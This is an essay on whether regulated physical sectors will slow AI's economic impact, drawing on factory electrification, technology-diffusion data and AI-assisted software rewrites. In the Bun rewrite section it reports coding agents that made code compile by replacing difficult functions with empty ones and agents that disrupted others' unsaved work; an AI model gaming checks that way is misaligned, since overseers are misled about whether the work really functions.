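# Whether regulated physical sectors will slow the real-world impact of rapid AI progress

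## The question and the terms it needs

Artificial intelligence (AI) advanced very quickly in 2026, but most people still saw doctors, drove cars and lived in houses much as before. The advance was clearest in mathematics. In September the AI company OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the rival company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how far the count of prime numbers can stray from a known estimate. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the proof the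 next day, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

The mathematicians needed no permits or volunteer patients. Changes in medicines, medical practice, road transport, building and factories face more obstacles and have usually taken years or decades. Will licensing, liability, approval procedures, physical capital and the limits of robots slow the effects of AI in the same way, and for how long? The answer matters for jobs, economic growth and takeoff speed, which is how fast the world goes from roughly human-level AI to far more powerful AI.

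### From capability to impact

Capability growth is improvement in what AI systems can do, which researchers judge from tests and completed work such as the Riemann proof. Societal impact is the change in output, prices, jobs, health or safety that follows from the use of AI. When capability grows fast and societal impact grows slowly, the two have decoupled. Decoupling can be temporary, and much of the dispute is about how long it would last.

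Economists class AI with electricity and computing as a general-purpose technology. *AI and the Economy* (2026) gives the three usual marks of such a technology: industries of all kinds can use it, it keeps improving, and it works best together with other inventions. The gains can come late partly because people have to make those other inventions first.

In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor divide the path from capability to impact into four stages. Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models. Innovation is the development of products that use those methods. Adoption is the decision of one person, team or firm to use a product, and diffusion is the wider social process through which adoption rises, sometimes with changes to firms, norms and laws. In slides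 for a talk of the same title, Narayanan gives a different measure for each stage: benchmarks, which are standard tests for models, for invention; trials of how much a product helps its users for innovation; surveys for early adoption; and economic statistics for what comes after. A record benchmark score is therefore evidence about invention but not about the later stages.

The diffusion lag is the time between a technology's first practical use and either its wide use or its visible effect on output. It already differs a good deal between sectors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the spread of AI coding assistants among software developers at one to four years after release. For AI systems in health care that match human diagnostic accuracy in research, it gives three to five additional years for regulatory approval, clinical integration and physician training. These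 figures cover only wide use, and an effect on national output may take longer.

### Five sources of delay

A regulated physical sector is an industry that acts on bodies, vehicles, buildings or materials and needs official permission to do so. Five things can slow AI's impact in these sectors.

Licensing is a legal rule that only approved people or firms may do a certain kind of work. In India, an AI system can draft a company's accounts, but only a human chartered accountant can certify them (*How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India*, 2026), no matter how good the draft is.

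Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused. When a human driver hits a cyclist, courts and insurers know whom to pursue. Indian traffic law, however, has no separate rule for software that drives alone, and legal commentators cited in *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* think the statute effectively rules out fully driverless cars. *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability* (2026) models firms under strict liability, which makes them pay for harm even if they were careful. In the model, a rare and very costly error can outweigh the savings from automating a task that software can already do.

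Premarket approval is the official permission a company needs before it can sell a product. A permit is the equivalent for constructing a building or a power line. Even if a computer quickly finds the molecule for a new blood-pressure pill, pharmacies can't sell the pill until it has been tested in patients and a regulator has approved it.

Physical capital means machines, vehicles, buildings and cables. A family that bought a car last year will probably keep it when a more advanced one comes out, and a hospital does not rebuild its wards each time its software improves. New equipment also takes time to make and money to buy.

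The limits of robots may also slow AI's impact. An AI model can generate instructions for fixing a leaking pipe under a sink, but someone still has to reach around obstacles, find the joint by touch and tighten it without cracking it. Robot plumbers would have to do this reliably in thousands of different kitchens, and manufacturers would have to build them in large numbers.

Licensing, liability and approval are legal obstacles, while physical capital and the limits of robots are material ones. A legislature or an agency can lift a legal obstacle in a day, or start with a regulatory sandbox, which is a limited, supervised exemption from ordinary rules for testing a new product. Legislation can't directly remove material obstacles, but they tend to shrink as firms invest, whereas a legal obstacle can last for as long as somebody defends it. The economist Eli Dourado, in *Heretical thoughts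 on AI* (2023), gives two American examples: supersonic flight over the country had by then been illegal for 50 years, and it took a pandemic to bring in even modest telemedicine.

The distinction is not always clear, though. Many safety rules exist because nobody yet knows how a machine will behave outside the laboratory, and repealing the rules would not provide that knowledge.

### The argument for delay

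Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI's effects will take decades because there are speed limits at every stage between a new method and its effects. They begin with decisions where errors can do serious harm. They had earlier compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individuals will do, in areas such as criminal justice, insurance and child protection, and found that most rely on simple statistical techniques that are decades old. They attribute this largely to safety. Their example is a tool made by Epic, a hospital software company, to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and swamped physicians with false alarms. The model had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is of little use for warning that doctor about sepsis.

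Products also have to improve through real-world use, at a pace that depends on how much risk people will tolerate. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of driving and collecting data, but it took more than two decades because developers could not safely put many more cars on the road at each step. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same wherever knowledge has to come from experiments on people, as in drug testing. They add that much of what an organisation knows is not written down, so the learning may have to happen again in each sector or even each firm.

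Users also take time to adapt. In an August 2024 survey, 40% of American adults reported using generative AI, which produces text, images or code, but based on the responses, it assisted only an estimated 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Those figures are now more than two years old and are weak evidence of use today, but trying a tool is still different from rebuilding one's work around it. Narayanan and Kapoor cite electrification, which raised productivity only after factories adopted new layouts. They write that their argument applies even if progress in AI methods becomes arbitrarily fast, so on their terms the Riemann proof is not evidence against it.

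Dourado starts instead with the industries themselves. He reasons that only big sectors can move the productivity of a whole economy, so we should ask what holds each of them back. In housing, he points to land-use policy, which is a matter of local politics. In energy, the obstacle is deployment, because anyone who wants to build a solar farm, a transmission line or a mine faces years of permits, public opposition and lawsuits. In transport, he lists crew-size rules for freight trains and the high cost of building subways in English-speaking countries. In health, the main obstacle is the clinical trial. By the figures he cites, the cost per patient had risen from $10,000 to $500,000.

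Dourado accepts that computers helped in limited ways, for instance in turbine design and oil exploration. But he argues that they did not remove the main obstacles, and that total factor productivity, which is output relative to measured inputs of labour and capital combined, has grown dismally since about 2005 despite the smartphone. The industry he was sure AI would disrupt is media, where no one needs a permit, but he estimates that media makes up perhaps 2% of world output. As a teenager, he watched a stuttering clip over a dial-up modem and decided that online video would never work. He was wrong about the technology, but he thinks he would have been right if he had predicted only that online video would add nothing meaningful to economic growth.

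Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, focuses on institutions. In a 2024 Bloomberg column that The Star ran as *AI's uneven effect on the US economy*, he separates organisations that can easily go out of business from those that cannot. A programming consultancy that ignores AI will be out of business in a year or two. A state university that teaches badly will probably still exist decades later, and a tenured professor who refuses to use AI in class may stay until retirement. Cowen puts significant parts of government, education, health care and the non-profit sector in the second group, which makes it large enough to slow overall growth.

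The slow sectors matter more as AI succeeds elsewhere, because goods that AI makes cheap take up a smaller share of spending and the slow sectors become a larger part of what is left to improve. In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (2025), Cowen connects this with the "cost disease" described by the economists William Baumol and William Bowen, in which the less productive sectors tend to take a growing share of the economy. He also stresses bottlenecks, or weak links, which are slow inputs that limit the whole because other inputs cannot replace them. If AI produces ten times as many good ideas for drugs, the speed of approval at the US Food and Drug Administration becomes the constraint. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input or good can replace another, and the lower it is, the more tightly bottlenecks bind. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026)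 likewise expects weak links to delay the large gains.

Cowen estimates that AI will raise annual growth by half a percentage point. He calls this "very much a guess" and says he is not pessimistic about the models themselves. He gave a similar estimate in a June 2026 talk, summarised in New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026), in which growth rises from about 2% to about 2.5%. Forecasters of explosive growth mean growth in total output of 30% a year or more.

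Those who expect rapid change answer that AI, unlike earlier technologies, can help with its own adoption. An electric motor could not redesign the factory around it, train the staff or draft the permit application. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, argues that future systems might adapt to the organisation they work in, learn on the job and solve the problems that hold up their own deployment. If so, the slow spread of past technologies is a poor guide, and so are today's productivity figures, which come from systems that cannot yet do this. One reply to Dourado, in the LessWrong discussion *Heretical thoughts on AI by Eli Dourado*, assumes that all his big sectors stagnate and still projects fast growth from computer chips alone. The writer estimates that the chip industry would become the main driver of faster growth around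 2040 if it grew by 30% a year, or around 2030 if it grew by 100% a year.

### How much of the economy is at stake

No official statistic covers "regulated physical sectors", so any figure depends on which industries one counts. The table uses value added for the United States in the second quarter of 2024. Value added is what an industry produces minus what it buys from other industries. The shares come from the Economic Report of the President's *Gross domestic product (GDP) by industry, value added, in current dollars* (2025).

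| Industry | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 10.0% |
| Private education, health care and social assistance | 8.7% |
| Construction | 4.5% |
| Transport and warehousing | 3.3% |
| Utilities | 1.5% |
| Mining | 1.4% |
| Farming, forestry, fishing and hunting | 0.8% |
| Together | about 30% |

The shares have barely changed since. In the second quarter of 2026, education, health care and social assistance together accounted for 8.7%, according to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Value Added by Industry* (2026), and manufacturing for 9.7%, according to the National Association of Manufacturers' *Facts About Manufacturing*.

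The 30% total excludes government, which is 11.3% of the economy and includes public schools and hospitals, and it excludes housing once it is built. The National Association of Home Builders (2026) puts housing services at 12.1% of the economy in the second quarter of 2026, including household utilities and the rent that owners notionally pay themselves. Adding housing services brings the total to roughly 40%, allowing for some double counting of utilities. But the table overcounts physical work, because it includes everything an industry does, such as the work of a hospital's billing office.

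A much larger estimate is that physical industries produce about 70% of private-sector GDP. The Progressive Policy Institute's *Mandel featured on Financial Times* (2017) gives the digital industries' share as about 30%, and the physical industries make up the rest. Conversable Economist's *Digital Forces and the Other 70% of the US Economy* (2017) notes that the estimate comes from a report the economist Michael Mandel wrote with Bret Swanson for the Technology CEO Council, an advocacy group of IT company heads. Mandel's *The Physical Nation vs The Digital Nation* (2016) also divides private industry into digital and physical parts, and finds that productivity grew by 2.7% a year in the digital part between 2000 and 2015 and by 0.7% in the physical part. His physical part includes all of retail, where most shops need far less permission than a hospital does, and his digital part includes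 finance and accounting, where licences are common. So although the 70% is a fair measure of how much of the private economy lies outside the digital industries, it is a poor measure of how much regulators can delay.

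## Electric power in American factories, 1880 to 1930

Electrification is the standard example of a technology that spread for decades before it raised productivity much. Thomas Edison's company opened the first commercial central power station in the United States in New York on 4 September 1882, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *History and the Census*. Factories probably began to drive machinery with electric motors the next year, but productivity in American manufacturing did not surge until the 1920s. Regulation played only a small part in this delay, so the case gives an idea of how long the need for capital and reorganisation can hold back a technology.

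### From one steam engine to a motor on each machine

*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes this history using the lectures, trade journals and textbooks of engineers of the time. In 1880 a typical factory had a single steam engine or water wheel. It turned iron or steel shafts, usually three inches thick, that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion from these line shafts to shorter shafts and then down to the machines. The shafts all turned from morning to night, even when few machines were in use, and one breakdown could stop a whole room. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, even if the work called for a different arrangement.

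At first, owners only replaced the steam engine with an electric motor. The Ponemah textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, installed motors in its basement beside the old engines, and one motor drove 1,200 looms through the existing shafts and belts. The mill could now draw power from a dam some distance upriver, but the factory floor was unchanged.

In the 1890s some firms split the long shafts into short ones and gave each group of machines its own motor. General Electric's works in Schenectady, New York, used 43 motors to turn about a mile of shafting in perhaps 40 separate shops. This "group drive" let a manager shut down one shop while the others kept running. A typical plant burned 20 to 25% less coal as a result. But fuel for power made up only about 0.5 to 3% of the cost of a finished product, so even a 25% saving on coal reduced total costs by less than 1%.

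The larger gains came with "unit drive", in which every machine had its own motor. This took five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, because each motor had to be strong enough for its own machine's heaviest load. But it removed the shafts and belts, so owners could arrange machines in the order of the work, run cranes overhead and let in daylight. The US Government Printing Office fitted forty more presses into the same building. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised manufacturers' reports of output gains of 20 to 30% or more from the same floor space, machinery and workers. Those were enthusiasts' own estimates, given at technical meetings, and the average plant may well have gained less. Still, the superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have put in electric drive even if it had used several times as much power as the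 belts.

New buildings came last. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) describes single-storey plants in which materials moved in a line from one machine to the next. The walls could be lighter because they no longer had to support the shafting, and a manager could rewire one department without stopping the rest. A factory that only swapped its engine for a motor saved fuel immediately but got none of the benefits of the new layout, which were larger.

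### Why owners kept the old plant

An owner who had already paid for a working shaft-driven mill could keep using it as long as it covered its running costs, so a new plant was worth building only if it saved enough to cover its entire cost. The economic historian Paul David, quoted in *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* (Pethokoukis, 2023), blames the slow pace of electrification largely on "the unprofitability of replacing still serviceable manufacturing plants". Electric utilities likewise had more success selling to firms that were putting up new buildings than to firms that already generated their own power. Devine mentions a shoe factory in Maine that was still turning its line shafts with an electric motor in 1962.

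The machines were another obstacle. Toolmakers had always built them with pulleys for belts, and in 1901 most still could not be connected directly to a motor. By 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted 30% of their models. As late as 1928 a textbook described the built-in motor as only a trend.

Few people knew how to design the new kind of factory, either. David points out that the principle was clear early on, but architects and engineers had to work out the details for many industries and sites, and they gained that experience one plant at a time. Some utilities tried to speed this up. From 1905, Detroit Edison lent motors to manufacturers and did the engineering and installation for free.

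Power supply also mattered. In 1909, factories generated their own electricity for 64% of their motor capacity. By 1919, they bought the power for 57% of it from utilities, whose large steam turbines and long-distance lines had made electricity much cheaper. David and Wright say electrification gained real momentum between 1914 and 1917, when utility rates fell substantially in real terms. They add that utilities could build regional networks partly because political changes had freed them from regulation by town governments. This is the clearest effect of regulation on factory electrification, and the regulation applied to the power companies rather than the factories.

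### The surge of the 1920s

*Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) puts the share of factories' mechanical power that came from electric motors at under 0.5% in 1889, about 5% in 1899 and 11% in 1904. Devine's figures for later years are 25% in 1909, 53% in 1919 and 78% in 1929. David dates the halfway point to the 1920s, but Devine's figures put industry just past it in 1919. Homes were slower to start. Only 3% had electric light around 1900, by David's count, and the share reached half in the 1920s.

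Productivity followed a similar timetable. For about three decades, total factor productivity in manufacturing had grown by less than 1% a year. David and Wright report that it grew by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929, and that growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups. Such a broad increase suggests a common cause rather than a few isolated inventions.

David notes that the gain came after the halfway mark partly because of algebra. In a simple version of the argument, a new method cuts unit costs by a fraction *s* wherever firms adopt it, and a share *p* of production has switched. If unit costs were 1 before, they now average 1 − *sp*, and productivity grows at the rate *s*(d*p*/d*t*)/(1 − *sp*). On a standard S-shaped adoption curve, d*p*/d*t* is largest when *p* is one half. The denominator is still shrinking at that point, so productivity growth peaks a little later.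 For a saving of 30%, the peak comes at about 54% adoption. In the early years, the number of users may double repeatedly while the average cost barely changes.

David also compared industries and found that the surge was strongly associated with the spread of secondary motors, which drive individual tools and machines on the factory floor. He and Wright found that capital per unit of output rose between 1899 and 1909 in all 17 industry groups they examined. In the 1920s it fell in all but two, and industries that electrified more tended to get more out of their capital.

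These correlations are between whole industries, so they cannot show that the factories with new motors were the ones that improved. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025) explains that better evidence is scarce because the original records of the Census of Manufacturing were destroyed, and instead uses state reports on individual North Carolina factories from 1905 to 1926.

War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 the hourly industrial wage, adjusted for prices, was 50 to 70% higher than a decade before. Higher wages gave factory owners a reason to reorganise, and the 1920s were a good time to invest in new plant. David and Wright attribute the size of the surge to these conditions coinciding with the spread of electric motors. If labour had been cheap and credit tight, the forty-year lag might have been longer.

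### The Solow paradox and the J-curve

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." This became known as the Solow paradox. According to figures David cites, total factor productivity in the United States grew by about 1.45% a year from 1929 to 1966 but by only 0.04% a year from 1966 to 1989, when firms were buying many computers.

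David (1989), in *Computer And Dynamo*, replied that in 1900 one could have said the same of dynamos, the machines that generate electric current. According to his later paper, computers provided 0.56% of the services that American business got from its durable equipment in 1979, 4.9% in 1985 and 13.8% in 1990. So when Solow made his remark, computerisation had got roughly as far as factory electrification had at the start of the century. American productivity growth picked up in the late 1990s, and Pethokoukis writes that David came to look prescient.

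Part of such a delay may be an artefact of measurement. Suppose 100 people in a furniture factory make 1,000 chairs a month. For a year, ten of them stop making chairs to redraw the layout and retrain their colleagues, and monthly output drops to 900. The hours worked are the same, so statisticians record a 10% fall in productivity. The ten people have produced a better way to run the factory, but the national accounts mostly leave this out. When the new layout raises output to 1,200 chairs a month, statisticians record a productivity increase of a third, although some of that is the return on an investment they never counted. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this pattern the productivity J-curve, in which measured productivity growth is too low while firms reorganise and too high once they benefit.

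The factories fit the J-curve only in part. By Devine's figures, output per unit of capital in manufacturing halved between 1879 and 1919, then rose by about half in ten years. But some of the fall was real. Under group drive, owners often added motors while keeping the shafts and belts, so they had more equipment for the same work. David also warns that firms in a transition spend money on projects that never pay off. A dip in productivity is therefore poor evidence of a coming boom, since an overrated technology would also produce a dip. To tell the two apart, one would need to know how much firms are spending on reorganisation and what they get for it.

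### Have the lags become shorter?

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) makes the widest comparison, covering 15 technologies in 166 countries. It estimates when each technology arrived in a country from how its use grew there. Use tends to climb steeply at first and then level off, so a country where it is still climbing steeply probably started late. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and the delay was shorter for newer technologies.

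*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a World Intellectual Property Organization working paper by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, extends the estimates to 31 technologies, including mobile networks and clean energy. The table gives a selection.

| Technology | Year of invention used | Countries | Average lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 38 | 119 |
| Rail freight | 1825 | 38 | 75 |
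| Electricity | 1882 | 73 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 60 | 39 |
| Tractors | 1892 | 86 | 65 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 35 | 56 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 63 | 14 |
| Electric vehicles | 1973 | 21 | 37 |
| Internet | 1983 | 43 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 32 | 2 |

Across the whole sample, lags have shortened by about two thirds for each century later a technology was invented. However, the fastest arrivals are all in computing and communications. Solar power and electric vehicles are among the newer technologies in this table, but they took about as long to arrive as electricity and cars.

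The trend is also less certain than it looks in the table. The lag for 4G is counted from when a company in Norway began selling the service. For solar power it is counted from a cell at Bell Labs, and for electric vehicles from a General Motors prototype, so the lags for these two slow technologies include years of development that the lag for 4G does not. The data also end in 2023, so a technology launched in 2009 cannot yet have a lag of 50 years. Fink and colleagues could use only 57% of their estimates. They dropped the rest as imprecise or implausible, including cases where a country seemed to have adopted a technology more than ten years before its invention.

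More importantly for the question of delay, these lags cover only the time until a technology arrives in a country. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) finds that countries have converged in when technologies arrive but diverged in how intensively people use them. Electricity reached American industry almost at once, but factories needed nearly four decades to gain much from it. Measured from a key invention to a visible rise in productivity, the lag was about 37 years for electricity (from the Pearl Street station to 1919) and about 27 for computers (from the microprocessor in 1970 to the pickup around 1997). By that rough measure, the lag shortened by a quarter, far less than the drop from 49 years to 6 in the table. If the count for computers starts with the first mainframes, the lag did not shorten.

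### Does the comparison hold for AI?

One objection to comparing AI with electricity is that electricity needed generating stations and wires, whereas AI reaches users through existing phones, computers and internet connections. This helps explain how generative AI reached so many Americans within two years of ChatGPT's release. The very short lags for mobile networks also support the objection, since operators could build each generation partly on the customers and sites of the previous one.

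The objection is right about the early part of the delay. Small factories could not get cheap power until the utilities expanded, and AI's users face no comparable wait, although its suppliers have to build data centres. But David and Wright say explicitly that power supply was not the whole problem. Large plants had their own generators from the 1890s, yet they mostly used them for group drive and lacked the layout to make fuller use of electricity.

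David has also answered critics who thought computers and dynamos were too different to compare. One group argued that computers were spreading much faster. They were right on the simplest measure, since electric motors took 25 years to go from about 0.5% to 38% of factory drive, while computers took 18 years to make a similar gain in their share of equipment services. David responded that the right comparison is with secondary motors, whose share grew by 26.2% a year from 1899 to 1914, against 26.4% a year for computers from 1979 to 1997. The economist Jack Triplett objected that computer prices fell far faster than electricity prices ever did. David cited an estimate that computer services became 7.9% cheaper each year from 1987 to 1993, and noted that electricity prices fell by 10% a year between 1912 and 1920.

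The match between 26.2% and 26.4% depends heavily on which series one picks, and David says such resemblances are more likely than not to be coincidence. His better reply is that the speed of the change depended on how hard it was to alter everything around the motor. The cost figures support him, because a factory that spent at most 3% of its costs on power had little to gain from cheaper power alone. A firm would likewise gain little from cheaper AI alone if AI were a small expense and reorganisation a large one.

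One or two episodes are a thin basis for a forecast, and this objection is harder to answer. Economists chose electricity as their example because its delay was long and its payoff large, and other technologies followed different courses. Devine notes that factory owners did not have to rearrange much when steam replaced water power. Around 1990, David used the dynamo's timetable to argue that it was too soon to be disappointed in computers. He never claimed that the timetable would repeat, and he wrote that the path of any such technology depends on business decisions and public policies still to come.

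If AI can help with its own adoption, as those who expect rapid change argue, it could shorten the part of the delay that came from scarce design knowledge, but it would do less to speed the replacement of mills that still work. A better design makes replacement more attractive, but the owner still has to pay for the new building and give up the old one, and in Devine's account few manufacturers would do that early.

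## Software development, the fastest adopter

A programmer can install an AI coding assistant in a few minutes. GitHub, the Microsoft-owned company that hosts much of the world's code, launched its assistant Copilot in June 2021. *Lessons Learned From Building GitHub Copilot(s)* (Aftandilian, 2024) reports that Copilot had 1.8 million paying users by October 2024 and wrote 50% of their code. By comparison, American factories took about thirty years to get half their mechanical power from electric motors, and a factory owner in 1900 had to put up a new building to get the full benefit of them.

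### Why so little stood in the way

Nobody needs a licence to write a website or a phone app, and firms can change most software without asking a regulator first. Regulators do review the code in pacemakers and aircraft controls, and banks answer to supervisors for their systems, but this section is about ordinary commercial software.

Errors in such software are usually cheap and easy to fix. Programmers keep earlier versions of their code, so if a shop's new checkout page fails at noon, they can restore the old one a few minutes later. They can also send repairs over the internet, without recalling vehicles or replacing machines. Mistakes can spread over the internet just as fast, though most do far less damage than the faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024.

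Tests probably matter most for AI. These are small programs that programmers write to run the software and check whether it does what it should. An AI agent (a model that carries out a task over many steps) can change code, run the tests, read the error message and try again, thousands of times if necessary.

Programmers can also build their own tools. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, began as one programmer's side project, according to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026). By contrast, a nurse who dislikes the hospital's record system usually has to wait for the vendor to change it.

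### Having it, using it and producing more

In October 2024 Google's chief executive said that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reported that by October 2026 AI was writing most of the production code at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory. The two figures cover different groups of programmers, so they can't be compared directly. They also measure the amount of code, not its value. An agent that writes 500 lines where a person would have written 200 raises AI's share without making the product any better.

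AI use among programmers was already very high in 2025. In that year's Developer Survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 84% of respondents used AI tools or planned to, and 51% of professional developers used them every day. The respondents were volunteers, who may be keener on new tools than other programmers.

Other firms were well behind. The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey asks firms whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. The share that had used it to produce goods or services rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to just under 10% in August 2025. In the information sector, which includes software publishers, it was about one in four, roughly ten times the rate in hotels and restaurants. Late in 2025 the bureau started asking about AI in any business function, and the share was about 18%, higher partly because the question was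 broader. The survey also gives a two-person bakery the same weight as a large bank, so it understates how many people work somewhere that uses AI.

Surveys of workers give higher numbers. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming ran the August 2024 survey that Narayanan and Kapoor cite. Their paper *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024) compares the spread of generative AI with that of the personal computer and the internet. About 20% of American adults used a personal computer three years after IBM launched its model in 1981, and about 30% used the internet three years after it opened to commercial traffic. About 55% used generative AI in August 2025, less than three years after ChatGPT came out. The comparison favors AI slightly, because its users already had a computer and an internet connection.

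The figures are lower when surveys ask how often people use AI or how much time it saves them. In the 2024 survey, 23% of employed people had used generative AI for work in the previous week, but only 9% had used it every working day. A year later it assisted about 5.7% of all working hours and, by the users' own estimates, saved about 1.6% of them, or 38 minutes a week averaged over everyone with a 40-hour job. The saved time may not increase output, since people can spend it checking the AI's work or go home earlier. These surveys are more than a year old and use is probably higher now, but a firm that reports having AI may still have gained very little from it.

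### Two large rewrites

In 2026 engineers used agents to rewrite a large working program in another language, which the trade had long regarded as a mistake. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* explains why such projects overrun. A team expects the rewrite to take nine months, but colleagues keep adding features to the old program, and the team then has to add those to the new one. The work can take two years or more.

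Bun is a set of tools for running and testing programs in JavaScript, the main language of the web. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, originally wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers have to release memory by hand. This had caused many crashes and memory leaks. Rust, another language, catches many such errors before a program can run. In May 2026, Sumner used Anthropic's Claude to rewrite all 535,496 lines in Rust in 11 days, a process he describes in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026).

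He first spent about three hours with Claude working out how each Zig pattern should look in Rust, which gave the agents a written guide. He tried the method on three files before starting it on all 1,448. For each task, one copy of Claude wrote the code and at least two others looked for faults in it. The reviewers saw only the change, not the reasoning behind it. At the peak, about 64 copies worked at once and produced some 1,300 lines a minute.

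None of this code worked at first. The agents began by untangling the dependencies between its parts. The compiler, which turns source code into a program a computer can run, then reported about 16,000 errors. The agents fixed those and moved on to Bun's tests. Within two days, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23. On 14 May, every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor, and Sumner merged the new code.

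The agents still needed supervision. Early on, some ran commands that interfered with the others' unsaved work. Later, agents told to make the code compile did so by replacing difficult functions with empty ones. Sumner mostly changed the instructions rather than fixing the code himself. The tests made this possible. They contain more than a million checks, and they worked on both the old and new versions because they were written in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript.

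They missed some faults. Sumner lists 19 that the rewrite introduced, all since fixed. In one case, a line of code looked the same in both languages, but Rust left it out of the finished program. Users also had to wait longer than the 11 days to get the result. Anthropic reportedly put the Rust version into Claude Code on 17 June, and Willison (2026) supported this claim by finding an unreleased Bun version number in his own copy. On 8 July, eight weeks after the merge, other users could still get it only as a test release.

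GitHub took a more gradual route with the software that runs Copilot's agent. Stephen Toub, an engineer at Microsoft, led its move from TypeScript to more than 800,000 lines of Rust. According to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026), the team completed the move in 128 pull requests, or batches of changes submitted for review. Engineer's Codex reports that the team kept the product in use and shipped 135 releases during that time.

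| | Bun | GitHub's Copilot agent |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 11 days | About 14.5 weeks |
| Staff | One engineer | One lead engineer, with a team behind him |
| AI bill | About $165,000 | About $120,000 |
| Lead engineer's estimate without AI | Three engineers for about a year | A whole team for one to two years |

The staff row needs a qualification. GitHub advertised its project as the work of one engineer and a team of agents. Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, calls this true only in a narrow sense, because Toub's colleagues reviewed the work and built the connections to other software. Even with that review, no human read all 800,000 lines. Toub estimated that he spent roughly three weeks on the project himself.

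The estimates in the last row come from the people who led the projects, and nobody did either job by hand for comparison. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a model the company had not yet released. GitHub sells the tool it used. Still, one person could not have typed half a million lines in 11 days, so the saving is large even if the estimates are too high.

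It is less clearly a gain in productivity. Sumner says that without AI his team would never have attempted the rewrite and would have kept fixing bugs one by one. The $165,000 therefore bought a more stable Bun that was 2% to 5% faster in his benchmarks, but it didn't save three salaries.

Rewrites also suit agents unusually well because the old program serves as a specification against which an agent can check its work. Engineer's Codex points out that a new product has no such reference, because people find out what it should do by trying things. Even in a rewrite, agents can miss behaviour that nobody wrote down. *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer* discusses a Microsoft job advertisement that set a goal of one engineer, one month and a million lines of code. It calls it dangerously naive to think that a few engineers with AI could modernise a system of several million lines within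 months, and mentions government and finance as places where managers would love to believe this. Sumner has met Microsoft's goal if only line count matters, since his change added just over a million lines in 11 days. But an old payments system without thorough tests would be much harder to rewrite.

### Do developers get more done?

The early experiments had conflicting results. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (2024), by Cui, Demirer, Jaffe and colleagues, covers three experiments with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. In each, randomly selected developers got access to a coding assistant. The combined results give an estimated 26% increase in completed tasks from using the assistant, with larger gains for less experienced developers.

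METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, got a very different result in early 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush, Barnes and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 16 developers who had worked for years on large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and improve. The developers listed 246 real tasks from those projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. They expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but the tasks took 19% longer with it. Afterwards, the developers still believed that AI had made them about 20% faster.

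The developers knew their code very well and held it to high standards. They accepted fewer than half of the AI's suggestions and spent time checking and cleaning up its code. The trial included only 16 developers, so the size of the slowdown is uncertain. The tools it tested are also nearly two years old, so it is poor evidence about agents that can port half a million lines of code.

The gap between developers' perceived and measured speed has remained more relevant as a finding, because much of the evidence on AI's benefits still comes from self-reports. For instance, Anthropic used a survey of its own staff in a February 2026 risk report. METR (2026) judged that the survey provided little information about the overall risk, citing the small sample, the framing of the questions, and its own research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

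In August 2025, METR began a second trial of how AI affects developers' speed, and it reported the results in February 2026 (METR, 2026). Developers who had also taken part in the first trial finished tasks in about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits in about 4% less, but both margins of error included no effect. A more serious problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to join, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for this reason. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks where AI probably helps most. The true speed-up was probably larger than 18%, but the trial cannot establish its size, so METR decided to change the design.

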